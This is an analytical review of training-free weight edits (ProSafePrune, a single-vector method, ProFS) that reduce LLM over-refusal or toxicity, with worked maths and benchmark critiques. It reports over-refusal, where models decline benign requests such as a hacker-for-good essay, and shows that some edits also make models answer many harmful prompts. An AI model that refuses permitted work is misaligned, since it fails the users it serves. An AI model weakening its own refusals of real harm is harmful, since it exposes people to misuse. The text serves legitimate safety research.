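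In LLaMA-2-7B, they apply this to all seven submodules of four middle layers, with $\lambda = 0.9$. Each of the 28 matrices needs its own three subspaces, since a direction in the output of Q has no meaning in the longer output of the gate matrix. The change to each matrix has rank at most 16. One could store the change to an attention matrix as two thin factors with 131,072 numbers in total, 0.8 percent of the number of weights in the matrix, and distribute it as a patch.

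The edited matrix filters every token of every prompt, whether or not the prompt is pseudo-harmful, so the edit can be selective only if the three kinds of prompt produce outputs in sufficiently different directions. Chen and colleagues find these directions from averages over whole prompts, but the filter acts on single tokens, and the output for the word "kill" may be quite different from the average for the sentence around it.

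### A worked example

Suppose that outputs have only three coordinates and that each kind of prompt has a single direction:

$$s=(1,\,0,\,0), \qquad u=(0.6,\,0.8,\,0), \qquad p=(0,\,0.8,\,0.6).$$

The harmful direction $u$ overlaps with the safe direction $s$ in the first coordinate and with the pseudo-harmful direction $p$ in the second. The third coordinate is specific to pseudo-harmful prompts. The dot product of $u$ and $p$ is 0.64, and removing the safe part of $u$ leaves (0, 0.8, 0), so

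$$\Omega = 0.64\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.8\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0.4096&0.3072\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the edit changes the three outputs as follows.

| Kind of prompt | Output before | Output after | Loss in second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-harmful | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.288, 0.6) | 64% |
| Harmful | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.472, 0) | 41% |
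| Safe | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | none |

The edit weakens the pseudo-harmful output more than the harmful one and leaves the safe output unchanged. If later layers trigger a refusal whenever the second coordinate is above 0.4, the model refuses both the harmful and the pseudo-harmful prompt before the edit and only the harmful one afterwards, as intended. But because the edit also weakens the harmful output, the edited model would refuse neither prompt if the threshold were 0.5. The edit works only if the refusal threshold falls in the gap it creates between the two kinds of prompt.

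Although $\Omega$ is a product of projectors, it isn't a projector itself. Applying a projector twice has the same effect as applying it once, but here $\Omega^2 = 0.41\,\Omega$, because $\Omega$ projects onto several directions that are at an angle to one another, and each step shortens the vector. So $\lambda=1$ removes only part of the targeted component. For example, an output of (0, 1, 0), which lies entirely along the direction that the edit subtracts, becomes (0, 0.59, 0). Removing all of it would take $\lambda \approx 2.4$, far outside the permitted range. The value of $\lambda$ therefore isn't the fraction of a component that the edit removes, and the same $\lambda$ can produce a strong edit in one matrix and a weak one in another.

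To check how much of the harmful signal their edit removes, Chen and colleagues applied $\Omega$ to the harmful directions of LLaMA-2-7B and measured the squared size of the result relative to the original. Averaged over the matrices in a layer, it was below 11.5 percent in every layer. They conclude that the edit does little damage to the encoding of real harm. However, a squared size of 11.5 percent corresponds to a vector about a third as long as the original. In the worked example, the same measure is $0.328^2$, or 10.7 percent, yet the harmful output loses 41 percent of its second coordinate. The edit could therefore weaken the harmful signal considerably, and we need tests with harmful prompts to find out whether that matters.

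### Testing the factors

Chen and colleagues tested the pseudo-harmful factor by dropping it from the product and changing nothing else. The scores are percentages for LLaMA-2-7B.

| | OR-Bench, compliance | PHTest, compliance | AdvBench, safety | JailbreakBench, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.0 | 61.5 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| Full edit | 73.0 | 94.5 | 98.5 | 94.0 |
| Without $\Pi_p$ | 90.5 | 96.5 | 79.5 | 71.0 |

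Without $\Pi_p$, the model answered even more pseudo-harmful prompts but also many more harmful ones. The worked example shows why. Dropping $\Pi_p$ there still turns the pseudo-harmful output into (0, 0.288, 0.6), but it turns the harmful output into (0.6, 0, 0). This points in the same direction as the safe output, so later layers could tell the harmful and safe outputs apart only by length. With $\Pi_p$, the edit affects a harmful output only to the extent that it resembles a pseudo-harmful one.

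Chen and colleagues don't report a similar test for the safe factor, but there is indirect evidence that this kind of edit needs one. A submodule's outputs usually share a large part whatever the prompt, and an SVD picks up this part first. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* that a similar edit against toxic language made GPT-2's text incoherent unless they excluded the shared part from the directions they removed.

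To see how the safe factor deals with this, suppose that harmless prompts give the output (10, −1), while harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts both give (10, 1). These outputs differ only in the second coordinate, but both point almost entirely along the first. Removing the direction of (10, 1) would therefore remove nearly everything. Multiplying by $I-\Pi_s$ first leaves only (0.20, 1.98) to remove, which lies mostly along the second coordinate. With $\lambda=1$, the edit maps (10, 1) to (9.80, −0.98), which has the same direction as a harmless output.

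But the edit also maps the harmless output (10, −1) to (9.81, −2.94). It shifts both kinds of output by almost the same amount, because $\Pi_p$ acts on the large part that they share. So the safe factor only partly protects harmless prompts. It keeps the edit from changing the part of an output that lies in the safe subspace, but the edit can still change the part of a harmless prompt's output that lies outside it. In the worked example, the safe output stayed the same only because $s$ and $p$ were perpendicular.

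The size of this effect in real models, with 16 directions for each kind, is unknown. Some evidence suggests that the edit also affects harmless prompts without alarming words. When Chen and colleagues decoded the last few layers of LLaMA-2-7B on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of ordinary multiple-choice questions, the model gave noticeable probability to words that often begin a refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The edit lowered that probability, which is probably a welcome change.

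### Why sixteen directions

To choose the number of directions $r$, Chen and colleagues measured how much the harmful and pseudo-harmful subspaces overlap. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of $U^\top V$ are the cosines of the principal angles between them. The first is the cosine of the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, the second is the same for the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The overlap score is the average:

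$$\text{Overlap}(r)=\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos\theta_i, \qquad \cos\theta_i=\sigma_i(U^\top V).$$

It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. When each subspace has only one direction, as in the worked example, it is the cosine between $u$ and $p$, which is 0.64.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the overlap fell quickly as $r$ increased, reached its minimum between 10 and 20, and then rose again. Chen and colleagues chose $r = 16$ and used it for all seven models they edited. They reason that the two kinds of prompt are easiest to tell apart where their subspaces overlap least.

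We would expect the initial fall if the first direction in each set is mostly the part that all outputs share. The later rise is at least partly geometric, because even unrelated subspaces overlap more as they grow. The average squared cosine between random subspaces of dimension $r$ in a space of dimension $d$ is $r/d$, which in 4,096 dimensions is 0.4 percent for 16 directions and 4.9 percent for 200. A minimum between the fall and the rise therefore doesn't show that harmfulness has about 16 dimensions.

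Minimising the overlap also works against the edit, because the overlap is what the edit removes. If the two subspaces were perpendicular, $\Omega$ would be zero and the edit would do nothing. Choosing the rank with the least overlap therefore means choosing the edit that removes the least per direction in the subspaces.

The behavioural results fit this interpretation. Chen and colleagues tried ranks of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 on LLaMA-2-7B. At ranks 4 and 8, the model complied with very many pseudo-harmful prompts but refused clearly fewer harmful ones. They attribute this to strong overlap between the subspaces at small ranks, which makes the edit remove too much of the real harmful signal. Performance also got worse above rank 16. Rank 16 was therefore a reasonable choice for this model, but changing the rank changed both the number of directions and the strength of the edit, so a smaller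 rank with a lower $\lambda$ might have worked equally well.

### One direction or several

Wang and colleagues reduce over-refusal with a single direction. They average the residual stream over 128 pseudo-harmful prompts and over 128 harmless ones, then take the difference. This gives one candidate direction for each layer and each token position after the user's instruction. They select the candidate whose removal most lowers the probability that the response opens with a refusal word, and call it the false refusal vector. They find a true refusal vector the same way, using harmful prompts in place of the pseudo-harmful ones.

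Removing the false refusal vector as it stands has a serious side cost. The table shows the percentage of prompts that LLaMA-2-7B answered.

| Direction removed | Harmful prompts | OR-Bench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 14.8 | 13.6 |
| False refusal vector | 46.1 | 100 | 90.0 |
| False refusal vector, orthogonalised | 3.1 | 65.6 | 57.6 |

The first version removed over-refusal almost completely, but the model also answered nearly half of the harmful prompts, so the two vectors must have much in common. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract from the false refusal vector $w$ its component along the true refusal vector $v$, scaled to length one:

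$$w' = w - c\,vv^\top w.$$

With $c=1$, the new vector is perpendicular to $v$, and removing it barely reduced the model's refusal of harmful prompts. Smaller values of $c$ keep some of the shared component and make the model more permissive, which is useful for borderline requests such as how to cut off a fish's head.

Wang and colleagues remove the part of the pseudo-harmful signal that is not shared with harmful prompts, while ProSafePrune weakens the part that is shared. Both methods reduce over-refusal, which suggests that pseudo-harmful prompts trigger refusals through both parts. Chen and colleagues found that ProSafePrune raised LLaMA-2-7B's compliance on OR-Bench to 73.0 percent, while Wang and colleagues' single vector raised it to 57.5 percent. They credit the difference to ProSafePrune's use of a subspace. But the methods also differ in which part of the signal they target, which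 layers they change and whether they edit Q, K and the MLP's up and gate matrices, so we can't tell from these results whether the number of directions made the difference.

Chen and colleagues also make a more direct, geometric argument. If a single direction controlled over-refusal, pseudo-harmful prompts about different topics should all give roughly the same refusal vector. They computed a vector for each of ten topics and measured its cosine with the average vector. The cosine was positive for three topics (hate 0.67, violence 0.68, privacy 0.73) and between −0.55 and −0.65 for the other seven. They conclude that over-refusal has several dimensions, which a single vector can't cover.

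These numbers can't be right as described if the ten vectors have equal lengths. Let $m$ be the average of $n$ vectors $v_i$ of length one. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^n v_i^\top m = n\,m^\top m > 0,$$

so the cosines must have a positive sum. The reported ones add up to −2.15. With unequal lengths, a negative sum is possible, but the hate, violence and privacy vectors would have to be about twice as long as the others. Another possibility is that the directions came from an SVD, where the sign of each direction is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues also mention that they measured the cosines between pairs of topics, which would settle the question, but they give no values.

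The signs don't affect removal, because a projector removes the component along $m$ whether it points forwards or backwards. The amount removed depends on the squared cosine, which averages 0.40. Removing the average direction would therefore remove about 40 percent of each topic's vector by squared size and leave 60 percent. This supports the claim that the vectors span more than one dimension. But a vector that separates alarming questions about violence from everyday instructions also encodes the topic of violence, so some of the remaining 60 percent may be unrelated to refusing.

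In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) ran an independent test with prompts sorted by task instead of topic. They studied cases where a model declines a legitimate task, such as translation, because the text involved is sensitive. They computed a refusal direction for each task and measured how much of the whole set of directions the best single direction could capture.

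| Model | Over-refusal directions | Harmful-refusal directions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

In all three models, a single direction captured over-refusal less well than refusal of harmful requests. But the difference is large only in LLaMA, and Maskey and colleagues describe the result as established for that model and weaker for the others. This matters because ProSafePrune's largest improvements are also in LLaMA models.

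They also compared two interventions on LLaMA. Removing the general harmful-refusal direction lowered over-refusal from 55 to 25 percent, but it also lowered the refusal of harmful prompts from 65 to 20 percent. Adjusting the model separately for each task eliminated over-refusal but lowered the refusal of harmful prompts to 30 percent. This suggests that the extra dimensions have practical value, though the original dataset contained only 48 over-refusals, all from two tasks. The general direction was not orthogonalised, so the result doesn't count against the method of Wang and colleagues. It also doesn't directly support ProSafePrune, which applies the same edit to every task.

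Another reason not to infer too much from angles is that different directions can have nearly the same effect. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, unclear requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. The cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were clearly different. Yet adding any of them to the residual stream made the model refuse more harmful prompts and more harmless ones, with almost the same trade-off between the two. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. One made the model stress that it isn't human, and another made it say that it hadn't understood.

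Removing directions, which is closer to pruning, gave more varied results. Removing a direction computed from a single kind of refusal had little effect on the mixed set of prompts in most cases. But removing one direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds eliminated 70 to 87 percent of refusals in the three models Joad and colleagues tested. A behaviour can thus occupy many directions and still depend largely on one. However, they measured how much refusal disappeared, and fixing over-refusal is harder because it requires removing some refusals while keeping others.

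The evidence that over-refusal vectors span several dimensions is therefore fairly good, at least for LLaMA models, but it doesn't establish that an edit needs several directions to work. A direct test would run ProSafePrune with one direction and with sixteen, adjust $\lambda$ until both versions answered the same share of pseudo-harmful prompts, and compare how many harmful prompts each still refused. Chen and colleagues argue that a single vector is too narrow to correct over-refusal, but their trials of different ranks started at four directions. In those trials, the edits with the fewest directions produced very high compliance but made the model refuse fewer harmful prompts.

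## How far the behaviour moves

Chen and colleagues tested ProSafePrune on seven models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and it reduced over-refusal in all of them. The reduction was large in the LLaMA models, which had refused most of the hardest harmless prompts before the edit, and much smaller in the Qwen models, which had refused far fewer.

### The main experiment

Chen and colleagues measured compliance on four benchmarks of pseudo-harmful prompts: they sampled 200 prompts each from PHTest and the hard subset of OR-Bench, and used 250 from XSTest and 300 from OKTest. They measured safety with 200 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. PHTest's prompts come from a method that An, Zhu and colleagues developed in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models* to automatically generate requests like "how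 to kill a mosquito". The models always generated the most probable next token, so each prompt had one fixed response, which the WildGuard classifier labelled as a refusal or not.

The table shows compliance rates for the first four benchmarks and safety scores for the last two, in percent, before and after the edit.

| Model | OR-Bench | PHTest | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
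| LLaMA-2-7B | 11.0 → 73.0 | 61.5 → 94.5 | 66.0 → 88.8 | 58.3 → 81.7 | 100.0 → 98.5 | 96 → 94 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 9.5 → 52.0 | 65.5 → 86.0 | 68.0 → 90.4 | 54.7 → 71.0 | 100.0 → 99.5 | 97 → 96 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 6.5 → 68.5 | 73.5 → 91.0 | 67.2 → 81.2 | 63.0 → 72.3 | 100.0 → 98.5 | 90 → 86 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 33.0 → 71.0 | 89.5 → 95.5 | 94.8 → 99.2 | 76.0 → 81.3 | 99.0 → 96.5 | 95 → 93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.5 → 91.0 | 93.0 → 96.5 | 96.0 → 96.4 | 83.3 → 85.0 | 99.5 → 98.5 | 92 → 88 |
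| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0 → 93.0 | 93.0 → 94.5 | 97.2 → 97.2 | 82.7 → 84.0 | 99.5 → 99.5 | 92 → 88 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.5 → 80.0 | 94.0 → 94.0 | 96.0 → 97.2 | 93.0 → 93.2 | 99.5 → 99.5 | 93 → 94 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models improved less because they over-refused less to begin with. This fits the two Qwen2.5 models, since the edit removed about the same share of OR-Bench refusals from Qwen2.5-7B (45 percent) and Qwen2.5-14B (50 percent) as from LLaMA-2-13B (47 percent). It doesn't fit Qwen3-32B, which refused more OR-Bench prompts than either Qwen2.5 model but lost only 18 percent of those refusals.

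Two of the published examples show the change. When asked for a personal essay about wanting to become a successful hacker who does good, the original LLaMA model declined because hacking is illegal, while the edited model wrote about a child who took old electronics apart. The original model also refused to design a chatbot for moderating harmful content, but the edited model designed one.

### Comparison with other methods

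Chen and colleagues compared ProSafePrune with three methods that also need no training. Self-CD runs the model twice for every token, with and without a safety instruction in the prompt, and uses the difference to make refusal words less likely. SCAN shifts the model's activations along a refusal direction, with the shift set separately for each prompt. Surgical is Wang and colleagues' single-vector method, described in the previous section.

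Each cell below gives the average compliance rate over the four pseudo-harmful benchmarks, followed by the average safety score over the two harmful ones.

| Model | Unedited | Self-CD | SCAN | Surgical | ProSafePrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 49.2 / 98.0 | 72.4 / 92.8 | 75.0 / 96.8 | 75.0 / 97.3 | 84.5 / 96.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 49.4 / 98.5 | 67.2 / 96.8 | 32.9 / 99.5 | 59.2 / 97.8 | 74.9 / 97.8 |
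| LLaMA-3-8B | 73.3 / 97.0 | 89.9 / 80.3 | 80.0 / 96.0 | 83.6 / 94.5 | 86.8 / 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.0 / 95.8 | 87.0 / 94.0 | 94.7 / 92.0 | 89.8 / 83.8 | 92.2 / 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.7 / 95.8 | 85.8 / 93.8 | 87.4 / 95.5 | 87.5 / 86.5 | 92.2 / 93.8 |

The comparison is clearest on LLaMA-2-13B, where ProSafePrune and Surgical had the same average safety score but ProSafePrune's compliance was almost 16 points higher. On Qwen2.5-7B, SCAN had higher compliance than ProSafePrune on all four benchmarks, including 96.0 against 91.0 percent on OR-Bench. SCAN's safety score was 1.3 points lower, but its overall average was better. SCAN also did better than ProSafePrune on OKTest with LLaMA-2-7B (99.3 against 81.7 percent), but it made LLaMA-2-13B refuse more harmless prompts than before.

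SCAN's erratic results may partly reflect less thorough tuning. Chen and colleagues searched for the best layers for ProSafePrune in each model and used pruning strengths between 0.6 and 1.0. For SCAN, they used the layer ranges its developers recommend and one threshold for all models.

The published tradeoff scores also count compliance twice as much as safety, because they are means of all six benchmarks. If the two counted equally, ProSafePrune's advantage over the unedited Qwen2.5-7B would shrink from 1.4 points to 0.4, but the ranking of the methods on that model would stay the same, with SCAN first.

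Chen and colleagues' comparison omits ACTOR, a method described in *Just Enough Shifts* that reduces over-refusal by fine-tuning a single layer. They adopted that paper's metrics but didn't test its method, so it remains unclear whether pruning does better than a small amount of training.

The timing test from the previous section used 200 OR-Bench prompts and allowed at most 256 tokens per answer. ProSafePrune took 16 minutes, SCAN 20, Surgical 21 and Self-CD 43. Chen and colleagues give no time for the unedited model. The edit shouldn't change the time per token, but a full answer is usually longer than a refusal, so a model that complies more often can take longer on the same prompts.

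### Better discrimination or fewer refusals

To estimate how much of ProSafePrune's effect comes from refusing less of everything, suppose that a model assigns each prompt an internal danger score and refuses if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose also that the scores of harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. A refusal rate of $r$ then means that the centre of the curve lies $z(r)$ standard deviations above the threshold, where $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The distance between the two curves is

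$$d' = z(r_{\text{harmful}}) - z(r_{\text{pseudo-harmful}}).$$

Moving the threshold changes both terms equally and leaves $d'$ as it was. Only a model that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt better has a larger $d'$. These are the values for JailbreakBench and OR-Bench:

| | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
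| Before | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| After | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

The value for the original LLaMA-2-70B is negative because it refused 93.5 percent of the harmless OR-Bench prompts but only 90 percent of the harmful JailbreakBench ones. The edit clearly improved the LLaMA models' ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Under these assumptions, if LLaMA-2-7B had reached 73 percent compliance only by becoming less cautious, it would have refused about 46 percent of the JailbreakBench prompts instead of 94 percent.

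In the Qwen models, $d'$ changed by no more than 0.2, which is within the sampling error. Their higher compliance could therefore come entirely from refusing less often in general. The calculation is rough because the scores may not follow bell curves and the two benchmarks differ in more than harmfulness. But it reveals a difference between the model families that the compliance rates alone don't show.

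### Reading a score from 200 prompts

If a model complies with a share $p$ of all prompts of some kind, the share in a random sample of $n$ prompts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 200 prompts and $p$ at 50 percent, the standard error is 3.5 points. The edited LLaMA-2-7B answered 73 percent of the OR-Bench sample, which gives a standard error of 3.1 points, so its rate for all the hard prompts is probably between 67 and 79 percent. The rise of 62 points is far too large to be due to chance in sampling.

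For Qwen3-32B, the rise from 75.5 to 80.0 percent means that the edited model answered 160 prompts instead of 151. If both versions were given the same prompts, the strength of the evidence for an effect depends on how many prompts switched in each direction, which can't be determined from the published averages. If nine switched from refused to answered and none switched back, a result this one-sided would occur about 0.4 percent of the time, assuming the edit had no systematic effect and a switch in either direction was equally likely. If 20 switched to answered and 11 to refused, the net change would still be nine, but under the same assumption an imbalance of that size would occur about 15 percent of the time.

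A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty about the true refusal rate. LLaMA-2-7B originally refused all 200 AdvBench prompts, but a model that answers 1.5 percent of such prompts would refuse all 200 about one time in twenty.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on the edited LLaMA-2-7B three times, sampling each word at random according to the model's probabilities. Compliance on OR-Bench was 73.8 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and they conclude that the results are stable. The small deviation shows that the score depends little on chance in generating the responses. Because the prompts were the same each time, the deviation leaves out variation from the choice of prompts, so it is not the score's margin of error.

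WildGuard's mistakes have a more predictable effect. If it labels a share $a$ of real answers as refusals and a share $b$ of real refusals as answers, the measured compliance rate is $b + (1-a-b)\,p$, where $p$ is the real rate. If the error rates are the same before and after the edit, the measured change is the real change multiplied by $1-a-b$, so the errors can shrink a change but can't create one. With $a$ and $b$ both at 5 percent, a measured rise of 62 points would correspond to a real rise of 69. The measured rise can exceed the real one only if the edit changes the error rates, for instance by making the model produce evasive responses that WildGuard mistakes for answers.

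### The same source for directions and test

The pseudo-harmful prompts that define the edit and the hardest test of its success both come from OR-Bench. Cui and colleagues report in *OR-Bench* that the collection has 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of roughly 1,000. Chen and colleagues do not describe any step to keep the test prompts out of the sample used for the edit, so the two samples may overlap.

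The overlap is unlikely to be large. Two random samples of 200 prompts, one from the whole collection and one from the hard subset, would share half a prompt on average. Chen and colleagues first selected prompts that seemed moderately harmful, which makes an overlap more likely. If one prompt in ten passed this filter, including all the hard ones, the samples would share five prompts on average. Even if both samples came from the hard subset, they would share an average of 40 of their 200 prompts, too few to explain a rise of 62 points.

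Similarity in style is a more serious concern. The same automatic procedure generated all the prompts in OR-Bench, so the edit could work best on prompts with similar wording. Results on the other benchmarks suggest that it also works elsewhere. In LLaMA-2-7B, it eliminated 70 percent of refusals on OR-Bench, 86 percent on PHTest, 67 percent on XSTest and 56 percent on OKTest.

### What the internal measurements show

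Chen and colleagues attribute over-refusal to "over-harmful encoding", in which the model represents pseudo-harmful prompts as more harmful than they are. Their main evidence comes from probes, small classifiers that predict a property of the input from a model's activations. For each submodule, they trained a logistic regression to distinguish safe from harmful prompts, then applied it to pseudo-harmful ones.

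In LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, the probes in the early layers classified most pseudo-harmful prompts as harmful, probably because of their vocabulary. The probes in the middle layers made this mistake less often. In the later layers, the predicted harmfulness rose again in LLaMA-2-7B but stayed much lower in LLaMA-3-8B, which also refuses fewer harmless requests. When Chen and colleagues pruned LLaMA-2-7B, the average predicted probability of harm in the pruned and later layers fell from 68.1 to 49.3 percent. After they trained the pruned model to refuse pseudo-harmful prompts, the average rose to 70.9 percent.

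These results fit the explanation, but the fall after pruning partly follows from how the edit works. In the previous section's worked example, the outputs were (1, 0, 0) for safe prompts, (0.6, 0.8, 0) for harmful ones and (0, 0.8, 0.6) for pseudo-harmful ones. A simple probe for telling safe from harmful would subtract the safe output from the harmful one, giving (−0.4, 0.8, 0), and classify an output as harmful if its dot product with this vector is positive.

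| Kind of prompt | Probe score before | Probe score after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Harmful | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Pseudo-harmful | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The pseudo-harmful score falls by 64 percent and the harmful score by 66 percent, because the edit subtracts a direction that the probe relies on. A lower probe score for pseudo-harmful prompts is therefore no evidence that the edit is selective, and Chen and colleagues report no corresponding scores for harmful prompts. The example also shows that a probe can score pseudo-harmful prompts higher than harmful ones, because it has learned only what distinguishes its two training sets, which may be alarming vocabulary or topic as much as harm.

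A probe's results can depend on the contrast it was trained on. Maskey and colleagues found that linear probes could distinguish over-refusal from the refusal of harmful requests, starting in the early layers. This is compatible with the early-layer results of Chen and colleagues, whose probes were trained without pseudo-harmful examples. Maskey and colleagues' finding suggests that the model has the information to treat the two kinds of prompt differently but doesn't use it well. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues link over-refusal to prompts near the boundary between what a model refuses and what it answers. On that account, part of the problem may be the position of the boundary rather than the encoding of the prompt.

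Chen and colleagues also measured the probability of refusal words in the last layers of LLaMA-2-7B, as they did for CommonsenseQA. The probability was much higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. It was also high for pseudo-harmful prompts until the edit reduced it. This shows that the edit had already weakened the tendency to refuse before the final layer. The measurement adds little evidence about the cause, because a model that is about to refuse will give these words a high probability.

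The edit itself is the best causal evidence. Changing the weights changed the behaviour, so the removed components must have contributed to the refusals. The edit does not show whether they did so by making prompts seem harmful or by promoting refusal more directly. One could test the first possibility by checking whether the prompts whose probe scores fell most are also the ones the model began to answer.

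### A second behaviour: toxic language

ProFS (projection filter for subspaces) is a similar edit that Uppaal and colleagues developed to make models produce fewer insults and obscenities. They use pairs of texts that open the same way, but only one continues with toxic language. At each layer, they take the model's internal vector at the last token of each text and subtract one from the other. This should largely cancel out whatever the two texts share, such as their topic.

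With one row per pair, the toxic vectors form the matrix $X^+$ and the non-toxic ones $X^-$. If $\mu$ is the average of the non-toxic vectors, the edit is

$$T=(X^+-X^-)\left(I-\frac{\mu\mu^\top}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\right),\qquad P=\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_iv_i^\top,\qquad W'=(I-P)\,W,$$

where $v_1,\dots,v_k$ are the first $k$ right singular vectors of $T$. The factor in brackets removes the average direction, which the edit has to preserve to keep the text coherent. Unlike ProSafePrune's $\Omega$, $P$ is a true projector, so the edit removes the chosen directions from the matrix's output completely.

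Uppaal and colleagues checked what the directions stand for by comparing them with the vectors GPT-2 uses to score each possible next word. The average direction matched commas and words like "and" and "the". The first two singular vectors matched obscenities and insults, while the third and fourth matched topics such as politics. They therefore removed two directions for GPT-2, and they removed ten for the four larger models.

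The edit changes only the second matrix of the MLP in each edited layer, which corresponds to the down matrix in LLaMA, and leaves attention alone. The main text and the appendix give different layer ranges. For GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, the edit starts at layer 11 in the main text but covers layers 15 to 24 in the appendix. The appendix range is probably the one used, because the main GPT-2 result is identical to the one listed for layers 15 to 24 in a separate comparison. For Mistral and OPT, the starting layer is 15 in the main text and 20 in the appendix.

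### Toxicity and capability after ProFS

Uppaal and colleagues compared ProFS with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training models on human preferences. DPO takes pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the weights to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the original model. Here the preferred responses were the non-toxic texts. DPO used 2,000 pairs and ProFS used 500.

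A classifier called Detoxify scored the toxicity of the models' continuations of 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text. Lower is better for both. Capability is the average accuracy on seven benchmarks of reading, reasoning and general knowledge.

| Model | Toxicity: original | DPO | ProFS | Perplexity: original | DPO | ProFS | Capability: original | ProFS |
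|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0 | 36.4 | 26.8 | 29.7 | 29.9 | 32.5 | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5 | 36.4 | 30.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 64.2 | 63.2 |
| Mistral-SFT-7B | 33.5 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 63.6 | 63.2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 46.5 | 45.3 | 43.5 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 13.8 | 51.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | 45.3 | 43.7 | 37.4 | 13.2 | 14.0 | 14.5 | 51.9 | 52.5 |

ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO in four of the five models. Its effect varied between models as much as ProSafePrune's did, from a 44 percent reduction in GPT-2 to 6 percent in OPT. Perplexity rose by 7 to 10 percent in every model except OPT, and in each of those four it rose more than with DPO.

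Average capability barely changed, but some individual scores fell. Mistral-7B's accuracy dropped by 3.0 points on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, and by 2.0 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The published average for the edited Mistral-7B is 63.6, but the table uses 63.2, the average of the seven individual scores.

ProFS also needs little data. With 50 pairs it lowered GPT-2's toxicity to 30.6 percent, while DPO with 50 pairs left it at 47.4 percent. The edit with 500 pairs took 16 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 187 for DPO.

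Uppaal and colleagues also applied ProFS to Mistral-7B, using 500 pairs from a dataset of broader preferences for harmless and helpful answers. GPT-4o mini preferred the edited model's responses to the original's in 78.2 percent of comparisons, against 74.1 percent for DPO. One published example shows why such rates need careful interpretation. Asked how to build a phishing site, the original model said that it can't work and gave a muddled explanation about encryption. The judge preferred the edited model's response, which began with a refusal but went on to say that the user could try and would probably succeed, and then probably get caught.

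### Why swapped labels hardly matter

Uppaal and colleagues swapped the labels of half the pairs, so that the toxic text counted as non-toxic. With these labels, GPT-2's toxicity after ProFS was 28.2 percent, almost the same as the 26.8 percent with correct labels. After DPO with the same swapped labels, it was 51.4 percent, higher than in the original model.

The explanation is simple. Swapping a pair changes its difference vector $t_i$ to $-t_i$, but the right singular vectors of $T$ depend only on

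$$T^\top T=\sum_i t_i t_i^\top,$$

and the two minus signs cancel. For example, (2, 1) and (−2, −1) contribute the same matrix to the sum. A small effect remains because the average direction $\mu$ comes from the texts labelled non-toxic, but Uppaal and colleagues found that the toxic and non-toxic averages point in almost the same direction.

ProFS would make practically the same edit if every label were wrong, because it removes the directions along which the paired texts differ most, regardless of which end is toxic. Badly matched pairs can still affect the edit. If the toxic texts were also consistently shorter or more informal, ProFS could remove part of that difference too. ProSafePrune is more vulnerable to wrong labels, because a harmful prompt placed among the safe ones would change the subspaces it compares.

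### The argued link to preference training

Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS is a less noisy version of a single step of DPO. They consider a simplified model in which the score of the next word $y$ is $w_y^\top W x$, where $x$ is the internal vector of the text so far and $w_y$ is a fixed vector for the word. According to their derivation, the first training step changes $W$ in proportion to

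$$\sum_i\left(w_{y_i^-}(x_i^-)^\top-w_{y_i^+}(x_i^+)^\top\right),$$

where plus marks the toxic text. The vectors $x_i^+$ contain a toxic component, so the step contains it too, mixed with noise that averages out only over many pairs. Uppaal and colleagues describe ProFS as extracting the same component directly, through the SVD, which would explain why it needs fewer examples.

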